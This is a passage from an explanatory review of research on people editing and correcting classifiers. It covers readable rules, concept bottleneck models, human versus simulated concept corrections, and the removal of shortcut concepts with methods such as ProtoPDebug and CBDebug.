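| Changes needed to turn the tree into the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
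| Editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

People who had edited the tree were much better at predicting the model's output, even with the tree hidden, partly because they had written or at least approved the rules. This helps with oversight, since people who can predict a model are more likely to notice when it does something unexpected. But the result does not show that editing makes people better at understanding a model somebody else has built.

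The accuracy figures provide little evidence about whether editing improves classifiers in general, because participants started from a guideline that fitted different data. The more closely they followed it, the more accuracy on the original data they could expect to lose. They moved the model towards the guideline, but the gain on the guideline's data varied strongly between tasks and was not significant overall. Those who edited with CoExplain had more accurate models on both sets of data than those who edited by hand. Those who edited by hand often had difficulty choosing cut-offs. Many also preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, and one remarked that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic.

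No group in this study only labelled cases, so Chen and colleagues simulated labelling for the heart disease task with a program that followed the guideline. It took 148 labels to match the models that people had edited with CoExplain. At 6.6 seconds per label, a rate from an earlier study, that would take 16.3 minutes, compared with 3.4 minutes of editing. But the participants had the whole guideline in front of them, while the program could convey it only one case at a time. People who already have a good rule are better off writing it down. It is harder to know what to do when they can recognise the right answer but have no rule for it, as with many of the comments.

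### When a better score is not a better classifier

HEPHA and CoExplain both display the model's accuracy while people edit. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) tested whether this kind of feedback leads to better classifiers. All 25 participants had studied machine learning or built models, so they were not lay users. They were asked to improve a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They saw 56 words one at a time and decided whether the classifier should keep or ignore each. For every word, the screen displayed the classifier's F1 with and without it, measured on 100 reviews. The researchers then tested the finished classifiers on 2,500 other reviews.

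On the 100 reviews, average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807. The participants saw this improvement, but it did not carry over to the 2,500 other reviews, where average F1 went from 0.774 to 0.763, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Some participants ended up with better classifiers and some with worse ones, and Wu and colleagues found no pattern in their choices that explained the difference.

The feedback was probably mostly noise. The classifier used about 6,460 words and phrases, so ignoring one of them should rarely matter much. Yet the two scores on the screen differed by four to five points on average, or four to five reviews out of 100. Someone who keeps the changes that raise such a score will mostly keep ones that raised it by chance. How positive or negative a word was influenced participants' decisions about three times as much as the score did, and 100 crowdworkers in a companion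 experiment weighed the two similarly. Relying on the words' meaning did not help either, perhaps because the classifier had already learned from the training reviews which emotional words were useful.

Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 editing sessions with different datasets, algorithms and ways of deciding. Edits tended to help slightly when there were only 500 labelled texts, made no reliable difference with 1,000, and tended to do harm with 5,000. The amount of data affected the final F1 much more than the edits did, so they suggest that labelling more texts may be a better use of people's time. However, these results apply to a very limited kind of editing, because neither the participants nor the simulated users could add an idea that was not already in the classifier.

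Readable rules can have the same problem. In *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics*, Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019) asked software engineers to build rules that find sentences about communication between the parties to a contract. Four of them started with rules that a program had learned from IBM's contracts, in the same OR of ANDs format as HEPHA's. One engineer, who was used to writing rules for text but had never worked on this category, reached an F1 of 0.78 on IBM's contracts, a score she could see as she worked, but only 0.11 on contracts from other companies. Another of the four reached 0.55 on the other companies' contracts, close to the 0.56 of a specialist with more than ten years' experience who wrote rules from scratch. The results depended heavily on the person, and four people are too few to show how much the learned rules helped.

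### Why images may be different

The experiments differ in what people could put into a rule, what they started with and what feedback they received:

| Experiment | Source of the vocabulary | Starting point | Score displayed during editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEPHA | Objects found by a vision model | Rules learned from a few labelled images | Accuracy on a small holdout set |
| Comment filters | The user's own words, plus suggestions | Nothing | None |
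| EluciDebug | Words chosen by the program or the user | Ten words and ten labelled messages | Number of messages sorted correctly |
| CoExplain | Columns of a table | A guideline rule | Accuracy on the training data |
| Film reviews | Words chosen by the program | A trained classifier | F1 on 100 reviews |

The source of the vocabulary probably explains much of the difference between HEPHA and the comment filters. HEPHA's predicate "has table" covers tables of any shape or colour because a pretrained vision model recognises them, whereas a word list covers only the words on it. One student complained that rules would require listing a thousand unwanted words, while ten in a prompt were enough for the model to generalise. In HEPHA's experiment, the versions with and without editing both used the vision model. In the comment experiment, a model that partly captures meaning supported the labels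 and prompts but not the rules.

HEPHA's users also had a better starting point, because they corrected a draft that the system had learned for their task, while the students had to invent every rule themselves. But the draft came from so few images that it left plenty of room for improvement. In the film review simulations, editing helped only when labelled examples were scarce. HEPHA's gain may therefore shrink as people label more images, just as labelling overtook editing in EluciDebug once the classifier could use all the words.

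HEPHA's gain may also come partly from the displayed score, if Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on the same holdout images used for that score. A false improvement of four points, as in the film review experiment, would account for nearly half of the gain. The comment experiment avoids this problem because the students saw their filters' scores on the test comments only after finishing.

A closer text equivalent of HEPHA would let people combine predicates such as "insults somebody" and "is about an organisation" with AND, OR and NOT, and have a language model decide whether each is true of a comment. Wang and colleagues propose something similar, splitting a long prompt into separate conditions so that users can see which one caused a mistake. Such predicates would give rules the broad vocabulary that word lists lack, and users could add one for an insult aimed at an organisation. But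 users would depend on the model's interpretation of each predicate, as HEPHA's users depend on the vision model to recognise a cabinet.

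## Correcting concepts for one image at a time

A HEPHA user can rewrite a rule but can't correct the vision model when it misses a cabinet in a photograph. In a concept bottleneck model, the user can mark the cabinet as present for that photograph. Such corrections often raise accuracy by five points or more in simulations where every answer is correct, but the gains have been small or absent when real people make them.

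### From image to concepts to class

*Concept Bottleneck Models* gave an older type of model its name in 2020. The first part of such a model estimates a value for each concept, such as the probability that a bird has a red wing, and the second part uses only those values to predict the class. Developers can convert an ordinary neural network by resizing one of its layers so that it has one neuron per concept, then training each neuron to match the labels for its concept. They need these labels only for the training images.

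The way developers train the two parts affects how well corrections work later. They can train the second part separately on true concept labels, the same kind of values that a correction inserts, or train both parts together, which lets the first part distort the concepts slightly if that helps to predict the class. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, joint training gave a lower error before any correction, 19.9 per cent against 24.0, but the separately trained model improved more when true values replaced its predicted concepts. An ordinary network had an error of 17.5 per cent, so using readable concepts reduced accuracy somewhat on this task, though it did not on knee x-rays.

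The design also gave some protection against shortcuts. The researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test photographs, and the jointly trained bottleneck model 48.2 per cent. Several species share each concept, so the background is less useful for predicting a concept, such as a red wing, than for predicting a species.

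### One correction in numbers

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) used a model small enough to work through by hand. It sorts photographs of sparrows into two species, Le Conte's and Savannah, using six concepts, each with a value between −1 (absent) and +1 (present). The model multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score s. The probability of a Savannah sparrow is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so the model predicts Savannah when s is zero or more.

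Suppose the photograph shows a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest, and the model has missed the stripes. The weights and values here are invented:

| Concept | Weight | Model's value | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −0.8 | +0.9 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Plain sides | −0.7 | +0.6 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
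| Crested head | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| White throat | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.54 | +0.54 |
| Striped chest | +1.0 | −0.6 | −0.60 | +1.00 |
| Score s | | | −1.07 | +0.53 |

At first the model gives Savannah a probability of 26 per cent and predicts Le Conte's. The user clicks on "striped chest", which sets its value to +1. The score rises to 0.53 and the probability to 63 per cent, and the model now predicts Savannah.

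If the user had instead switched "crested head" to present, the score would have risen only to −0.35 and the prediction would have stayed the same. Participants saw which concepts the model had detected and knew which species each one favoured, but the screen didn't show the weights.

### When a program makes the corrections

Researchers usually test these models with a program instead of users. The program replaces predicted concept values with stored correct ones, recomputes the classes and counts how many are now right. In the original x-ray experiment, the model graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Replacing two of its ten concepts cut the typical error (the root mean square error) from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The program replaced concepts in an order the researchers had worked out beforehand on other x-rays. For the bird images, it picked groups of concepts at random, and it took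 several groups to produce a large gain.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* calls the bird results optimistic. The stored labels came from a majority vote for each species, so the test assumed that all birds of a species look alike and that the person correcting the concepts makes no mistakes. The paper also says that only careful studies with people could show whether a radiologist and a model together do better than either alone.

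Recent simulations report similar gains. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) increased the value of every concept that the stored labels marked as present. Accuracy rose from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent on ImageNet and from 76.5 to 83.2 per cent on birds. Even with stored labels, the changes turned 9.9 per cent of the correct bird predictions into errors. The labels may also have made the test too easy. An object detector produced them, and it searched each training image only for concepts associated with that image's true class. If the researchers labelled the test images in the same way, each correction revealed information about the true class.

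*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes several captions for an image, a filter removes any class names, and a second model predicts the class from the captions alone. To simulate "human intervention", a program looked up the true class and added the phrase most strongly associated with it to each caption. On images from the 20 classes with the most errors in each of three datasets, accuracy rose from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent for flowers, from 62.3 to 75.2 for a general set of 100 classes, and from 41.7 to 55.5 for birds. These gains show that the classifier responds to the text, but they are poor evidence about human correction, because a person who knew which phrase to add would already know the class, and the phrase need not describe anything visible in the picture.

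Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, used pictures of two types of fictional robots to test what happens when corrections are imperfect. They had written the rule that decides each robot's type, so they knew the true value of every concept. The table gives the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model with corrections from different sources. A program chose which concepts to correct, starting with those most likely to change the prediction.

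| Concepts corrected per robot | Perfect answers | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| No limit | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert was right about each concept 80 per cent of the time, and more corrections from this expert made the model worse. The later corrections presumably replaced values that were mostly right already with answers that were wrong one time in five. The language model also answered about 80 per cent of questions correctly, but its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Averaged over two sets of concepts, the expert's corrections produced 42 per cent of the gain from perfect answers, and the language model's produced 11 per cent.

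Even perfect corrections can't supply a concept that the model lacks. Skirzyński and colleagues trained one version of the model on robots with only six of the ten possible foot shapes. With every concept corrected, it classified 92 per cent of robots with those six shapes correctly, but only 77 per cent of robots with the other four.

Correct answers can also lower a model's accuracy. When an automatic system had labelled the concepts in the training data, perfect corrections reduced the standard model's accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent. The cause was leakage, meaning that the exact concept values carry information about the image beyond the concepts they name. Replacing a value of 0.83 with 1 deletes any such information. To check this, the researchers replaced the model's concept values with the same values rounded to 0 or 1. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount, although rounding had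 not changed which concepts counted as present.

People are also sometimes unsure, for example when a bird's tail is out of sight. Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, simulated this with chest x-rays and handwritten digits by using intermediate values as corrections instead of a firm yes or no. The gains from correction shrank sharply. Training the models on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

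### Clinicians and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people made the corrections. In the first, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". It classified 88.5 per cent of its test images correctly, but 70 per cent of the images in the study.

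In the second, 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack, a card game in which players try to get as close to 21 as possible without going over. The model identified concepts from a picture of the table, such as the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card, and then suggested a move. In tests, one version of the model chose the right move 98.9 per cent of the time. The other did so 81.3 per cent of the time, because the researchers had trained it with aces and sevens in a different style.

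All 12 clinicians and 52 of the 104 players could change the concepts. Each concept had a slider from 0 to 1, and moving it updated the model's prediction at once. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if the person moved the concept's slider only once for that image and to within 0.1 of 0 or 1. They classed all other changes as adjustments, which people made when they were unsure or wanted to see how the model would react.

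| | Clinicians | Blackjack players |
|---|---|---|
| Could change concepts | 12 | 52 |
| Did so at least once | 7 | 23 |
| Changes made | 93 | 243 |
| Images or moves with a change | About 32 | About 60 |
| Corrections | 48 | 83 |
| Adjustments | 45 | 160 |
| Changes that altered the model's prediction | 14 | 29 |
| Changes later reversed | 11 | 60 |

Two clinicians made almost 60 of the 93 changes. The players used the sliders even less often. The 52 players who had sliders each played 14 games with the model's help, 728 in all, and changed concepts in at most 8 per cent of them.

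Furby and colleagues used agreement with the model as a measure of trust. Players agreed with the model on 86.7 per cent of the moves where they had changed a concept and on 77.1 per cent of the others. But the first figure includes agreement with any suggestion the model made for that move, whether before, during or after the changes. When players had changed a concept, they chose the model's original suggestion 76.7 per cent of the time, about as often as on other moves, and its final suggestion 83.3 per cent of the time. A player who already wanted to stop drawing cards could move the sliders until the model suggested the same, which would raise agreement even if the player's trust had not increased.

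The clinicians, by contrast, agreed with the model less often when they had changed concepts. They chose its original diagnosis for 65.6 per cent of those images and 81.8 per cent of the rest. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that changing concepts helped clinicians trust the model about as much as its 70 per cent accuracy warranted. The clinicians may equally have changed concepts because they already doubted the diagnosis.

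Neither study found a significant gain in accuracy. The clinicians who changed concepts got 78.6 per cent of diagnoses right, and those who did not got 78.0 per cent. For players who used the sliders, the p-value was 0.27 when compared with people who had no sliders and 0.195 when compared with people who had sliders but left them alone. The table breaks down the share of moves that players got right. Saliency maps are heat maps that mark the parts of the picture that influenced a concept.

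| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders and saliency maps, used | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| Sliders and saliency maps, not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |

With the inaccurate model, players who used the sliders did better than those who didn't, as one would expect if corrections help when the model is wrong. But each group had 13 people, who chose whether to use the sliders, so some of these figures come from only a few players. The best results came from people who could see the accurate model's concepts but not change them. Across both models, seeing the concepts improved accuracy compared with seeing only the suggested move (p = 0.042).

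### Trusting the model too much after changing it

Furby and colleagues found that agreement rose without a rise in accuracy, and they conclude that changing concepts can lead to over-trust. This is doubtful as a general description of the players. Players with the accurate model agreed with about 80 per cent of suggestions from a system that was right 98.9 per cent of the time, so on the whole they trusted it too little.

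The risk is that a player who miscounts an ace and "corrects" the total gets a suggestion for the wrong hand, and that suggestion looks like any other. When the researchers recomputed the models' predictions from the concepts as people had left them, the accurate blackjack model did worse than before and the skin model mostly did no better. Only the inaccurate blackjack model did as well as before or better. Someone who followed the recomputed suggestion would often have been relying on their own mistake or on a change they had made as an experiment and not undone.

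A related study, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always …* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), suggests another way interaction can mislead. It used a bird classifier that compares patches of a photograph with patches of training images. Users could choose which of 49 patches the classifier should use, see the new prediction, and then accept or reject the original one. The 18 participants were machine learning experts, mostly master's and PhD students, so they probably understood the tool better than most users would. They made 1,400 decisions, about half on photographs the classifier had got wrong.

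Their decisions were right 72.68 per cent of the time with a fixed explanation and 73.57 per cent when they could redirect the classifier's attention, which was not a significant difference. When the original prediction was wrong, the figures were 60.13 and 59.39 per cent. The results depended on what happened when people selected other patches:

| Original prediction | After the user chose other patches | Correct decisions |
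|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Became wrong | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong class | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Became right | 65.43% |

Participants seem to have taken a stable prediction as a sign that it was correct. This helped when the classifier was right, but they also accepted almost half of the wrong predictions that stayed the same. A classifier that relies on a shortcut could easily pass this test, because its wrong answer would not change as long as the chosen patches included the shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that attention was rarely the problem, because the birds were mostly large and centred, and that the underlying classifier was often too weak for redirecting its attention to help.

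### Seeing concepts and changing them

Furby and colleagues had too few participants to detect modest effects. Bogani and colleagues ran a much larger study and analysed data from 705 lay people in Britain. Of these, 342 classified sparrows, and 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent with a model that used concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". Each person received one of four levels of help and classified ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly. The table shows the share of correct answers.

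| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Letting people change concepts, rather than only see them, improved results by at most one point, and neither version was significantly better than showing the predicted class alone. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

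Bogani and colleagues are nevertheless more positive about interaction. When they left out the 30 people who never changed a sparrow concept, accuracy among the rest of the group rose to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent for the predicted class alone (p = 0.049). Participants were also right on 88 per cent of the sparrows for which they changed a concept, compared with 79 per cent of the others. People who use an optional feature may simply be more careful, but the researchers argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out the same kind of people in the email study brought no comparable improvement.

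The email results suggest that carefulness did matter, though. Compared with unaided participants, those who could change concepts had 1.65 times the odds of answering correctly, and those who changed at least one had 2.04 times the odds. Changing concepts is very unlikely to have caused the higher odds in the second group, since people did no better on emails where they made changes than on emails where they made none. To separate the effect of the corrections from differences between the people who make them, a study would have to require some participants to check every concept.

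### Why people gain less than programs

The model classified all 59 of its test photographs correctly when all six sparrow concepts were correct, compared with 81.4 per cent when it used its own readings of the concepts. A simulation would therefore show a gain of almost 19 points. People who could make the same corrections answered 83 per cent of questions correctly, but only 60 per cent of those about sparrows the model had got wrong.

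One reason is that they left most errors in place. They changed 33 per cent of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5 per cent of those it had right. Right concepts are much more common, so even a low rate of changing them can offset much of the benefit of the repairs. On a photograph with one wrong concept and five right ones, these rates give an average of 0.33 repairs and 0.25 new errors. For an email with the same mix, where the rates were 22 and 9 per cent, the averages are 0.22 repairs and 0.45 new errors, although people may have undone some of these changes before answering. A simulation with stored labels makes every repair and adds no new errors.

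Errors are also less clear-cut than stored labels make them seem. Two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in the study's items, and they agreed on 90 per cent of values for the sparrows but only 74 per cent for the emails. Whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion. Even correcting all the email concepts would have raised the model's accuracy only from 92.3 to 93 per cent.

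People made many changes to explore rather than to correct. In the blackjack study, about two thirds of changes were adjustments, and people later reversed a quarter of all changes. Exploring can teach someone how the model works, and Furby and colleagues found that people did less of it as they gained experience. But it takes time on each image, and a simulation that counts only repairs leaves it out. Bogani and colleagues point out that the sliders may have added to the confusion, because it's hard to say what it means for the dealer's card to be a ten to degree 0.4.

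The model may also weigh concepts differently from its user. The clinicians' changes mostly made the skin model's concepts more accurate, but only 14 of the 93 changes altered a diagnosis, and the diagnoses did not improve overall. Furby and colleagues suspect that the clinicians were correcting concepts that mattered to them but not to the model's diagnoses. In blackjack, someone who plays by a different strategy from the one in the training data can make every concept correct and still get a suggestion they disagree with. The simulation with robots avoided this problem because its program chose the concepts most likely to change the prediction. People who can't see the weights have to correct whatever looks wrong, perhaps the crest, whether or not it affects the prediction.

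The blackjack players learned which concepts needed correcting. Over the session, they made fewer changes to concepts that the model had predicted correctly, but they kept making about two changes per move when it got a concept wrong. Players with the inaccurate model kept seeing the same errors because it had been trained on aces and sevens in a different style. Each correction applied to only one move, so they had to make another when the next ace appeared.

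## Removing a wrong concept from the whole model

Correcting a concept for one image leaves a shortcut in place, because the model's weights stay the same. For example, a bird classifier that treats "sea" as strong evidence for a waterbird may mislabel a photograph of a warbler on a pier, because it detects the sea correctly but gives it too much weight. To remove the shortcut, a user has to mark the sea as irrelevant across all images.

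### From marking images to marking concepts

Users can't convey this through labels either. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) pointed out that a classifier can be right for the wrong reasons. If it recognises a gull only by the sea behind it, the label is already correct, so the user has no label to fix. In their method, the program shows which parts of an example influenced the prediction, and the user marks the irrelevant ones. The program then makes several copies of the example, replaces the marked parts in each copy with something else, and keeps the label. Training on gulls with the sea replaced should make the classifier rely less on the sea.

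He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention*, tested a similar idea with 16 students who had some experience of machine learning. The classifier recognised boats partly by the water and aeroplanes partly by the sky. Participants saw a heat map of the regions that influenced each prediction, then left-clicked regions the classifier should use and right-clicked regions it should ignore. Retraining penalised the distance between the centre of the heat map and the left clicks, and any heat in the right-clicked regions. For comparison, participants also drew outlines around the objects. They worked for 45 minutes under each of four conditions, starting from a classifier that was 81.1 per cent accurate.

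| How people marked images | How the system chose images | Seconds per image | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | At random | 8.7 | 82.0% |
| Clicks | At random | 6.7 | 82.2% |
| Outlines | By typical heat maps | 7.3 | 83.1% |
| Clicks | By typical heat maps | 5.3 | 84.3% |

Twelve of the 16 participants preferred clicking, which was clearly faster. But clicking made almost no difference to accuracy when the system chose images at random, and choosing images with typical heat maps helped more. None of the conditions retrained the network without people's marks, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. The test photographs also came from the same collection, where boats float on water, so a higher score doesn't prove that the network stopped using the water.

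Both methods still require people to go through images one at a time. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduced ProtoPDebug, which lets users correct concepts instead. It works with networks that store prototypes, small patches from training images, and classify a new image by how closely its parts resemble them. A user who finds a prototype of the sea can forbid it. ProtoPDebug then adds the patch to a list of forbidden concepts and retrains the network with a penalty for any prototype that resembles one. The correction applies to all images, unlike an outline of a bird, which helps only with the photograph it was drawn on.

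To test this, they pasted coloured squares onto the training photographs of three of five bird species, using one colour per species. With one mark for each colour, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained without the squares. A competing method that learns from outlines did worse, even with an outline for every training image (about 200). Natural backgrounds were harder to correct. After a correction removed tree branches from the prototypes for one species, the network began using a chain in the photographs instead, so someone had to mark the chain as well.

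### Deleting a concept without retraining

The simplest model-wide correction is to set a concept's weight to zero. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduced a model that makes this easy. It takes a trained network such as CLIP, measures how strongly an image's features match each concept in a list, and multiplies these values by weights to score each class. The concepts can be plain words, so a person can read the list and choose which to remove.

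Deletion can upset the balance between classes, though. Here is an invented example with a gull photographed at sea:

| Concept | Supports | Weight | Value in this image | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | Waterbird | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sea | Waterbird | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Olive tail | Landbird | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Forest | Landbird | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The model scores the gull 4.2 for waterbird and 1.0 for landbird. If the user deletes "sea" but overlooks "forest", the waterbird score drops to 0.6 and the model misclassifies the gull as a landbird. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore tried rescaling the edited class's remaining weights, multiplying each by 1 + (total deleted weight / total remaining weight). In the example, the factor is 1 + 4/1 = 5, which raises the beak's contribution from 0.6 to 3.0 and corrects the prediction. In ten tests where the researchers knew the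 shortcut, deletion alone raised accuracy from 65.6 to 68.6 per cent, and deletion with rescaling raised it to 75.0 per cent.

Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers then chose which concepts to delete. In each of nine scenarios, the training images of one class shared an irrelevant object. For example, every training image of a keyboard also showed a cat, but the test images did not. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for that class and could delete any of them, without seeing how accuracy changed. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34 seconds. At the fastest pace in the study by He and colleagues, a person would have marked six images in that time.

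| What happened to the model | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% |
| Random deletion of as many concepts | 60.4% |
| Deletion by participants | 71.9% |
| Deletion by a program that could see the test accuracy | 74.0% |
| Retraining on images from the test conditions | 82.4% |

Random deletion made the model slightly worse, so the gain of almost ten points came from participants' judgement about which concepts to delete. Their gain was over 80 per cent of that achieved by a program given the answers. All 30 participants improved the model on average, but only eight improved it in every scenario. The gain ranged from 27 points for keyboards with cats to three for paintings with lamps. The gap between the participants' result and the last row shows the limit of deletion, which can remove bad evidence but can't teach the model to use better evidence.

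### When deletion backfires

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra found that deletion can also make a model much worse. They recruited six computer science graduate students, who were experts in the technology but not in birds. Each student reviewed four models, one of each type for each of two datasets. The datasets were Waterbirds and a version of MetaShift in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the shortcut is whether the photograph was taken indoors or outdoors.

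The two types of model were the text-based model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues and PIP-Net, which uses image patches as prototypes. According to *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), PIP-Net finds the strongest match for each prototype k anywhere in the image, sₖ, and multiplies it by a weight that can't be negative. The score for a class is the sum of these products, so a prototype can raise a class's score but never lower it. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, a paper on fractures and skin cancer, had already reported that people could correct the model's reasoning by hand by switching off unwanted prototypes.

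When the students deleted the concepts they considered misleading, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 71.9 to 74.4 per cent with PIP-Net but fell from 25.8 to 13.9 per cent with the text-based model. Enouen and Galhotra suspect the difference comes from the number of concepts. PIP-Net used 100 to 200, so plenty remained after the deletions. The text-based model used only 10 to 30 and relied so heavily on the background that it had learned little about the birds. The students correctly identified the shortcut, but deleting it left the model with little else to use. In the keyboard scenarios, by contrast, only one class out of five had a planted shortcut.

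Ordinary retraining after the deletions doesn't solve the problem, because using the background still improves accuracy on the training images. In one text-based model, "forest" and "tree" were among the five most important concepts for landbirds. After deletion and retraining, neither was in the top five, but "bamboo" was. On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as evidence for a cat.

### How CBDebug turns marks into training data

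Enouen and Galhotra's solution, CBDebug, uses people's marks to change the training data as well as the model. It works in five steps:

1. A person reviews the model's concepts and marks the misleading ones, which the program deletes.
2. The program measures how strongly each marked concept appears in every training image. Ten marks on Waterbirds would produce 47,950 scores.
3. It gives more weight to images in which the marked concepts don't match the class as they usually do, such as waterbirds on land.
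4. It adds marked concepts to some of the other images, without changing their labels.
5. It retrains the model on the altered and reweighted images.

To calculate the weights, the program makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels at random. In this copy, the background no longer predicts the class. The program then trains a small classifier to tell whether a combination of class y and concept scores v comes from the original data or the shuffled copy. If η(y, v) is the estimated probability that it comes from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is

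u = η(y, v) / (1 − η(y, v))

If the scores identified the background perfectly, the weights could be calculated from the Waterbirds counts. The original data has 56 waterbirds on land. Shuffling would produce about 825, because 1,113 images show waterbirds and 74 per cent of all backgrounds are land. A waterbird on land therefore comes from the shuffled copy with probability 825/(825 + 56), or 0.94, and its weight is 825/56, or 14.7. The table compares these ideal weights with the average weights that CBDebug calculated from one participant's marks.

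| Group | Images | Expected after shuffling | Ideal weight | Weight from one person's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The real weights weaken the link between bird type and background but don't remove it. In the original data, 95 per cent of waterbirds and 5 per cent of landbirds appear on water. The real weights change these figures to about 61 and 12 per cent, while the ideal weights would make both 26 per cent. Some of the shortcut remains because the marked concepts are only a rough guide to the background.

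Reweighting also requires exceptions in the training set. It couldn't help if there were no photographs of waterbirds on land, and even here the 56 that exist must have a great deal of influence. The fourth step is meant to help by altering images, and the lower an image's weight, the more likely the program is to alter it. For PIP-Net, the program pastes in patches of the marked concepts. For the text-based model, it blends the photograph with a generated picture of a marked concept, in a ratio of three to one. For example, it might add bamboo to a photograph of a duck on a lake, so that the model learns that bamboo doesn't rule out a waterbird.

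### Results and their spread

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across three starting models in the first row and six sessions in the other rows.

| Method | Text-based, Waterbirds | Text-based, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
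| Deletion alone | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
| Deletion, ordinary retraining | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| ProtoPDebug | – | – | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 52.4 ± 1.4 |
| Reweighting without added concepts | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

CBDebug improved on the original in all four cases, by 26 points in one and five to eight in the others. A worst-group accuracy of 51.9 per cent is still about what guessing would achieve on a two-class task.

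For somebody who will correct a model only once, the spread of results matters as much as the average. With the text-based model on Waterbirds, a session one standard deviation below the average would end at about 36 per cent, and a session one standard deviation above it at about 68. Deletion alone was just as unpredictable, with an average of 13.9 and a standard deviation of 15.8. A spread that large is possible only if at least one session ended above the original 25.8, so deletion raised the score in at least one session and left it near zero in others. The six sessions also started from only three trained models per combination, so they are less informative than six independent tests.

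ProtoPDebug did not improve PIP-Net, although it had worked perfectly on coloured squares. A likely reason is that a blue square looks the same in every photograph, while water and woodland vary, so a penalty for resembling a few forbidden patches misses most of the ways a background can look.

CBDebug sometimes replaces the deleted concepts with ones that aren't sensible, and a person who checked only whether the marked concept was gone could miss the problem. On Waterbirds, the new list for waterbirds included "duck-like body" but also "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape", which are less sensible but still describe birds. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, the model stopped using "male face" as evidence for dark hair. Its new top five concepts were "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house".

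### What the person added and what the algorithm added

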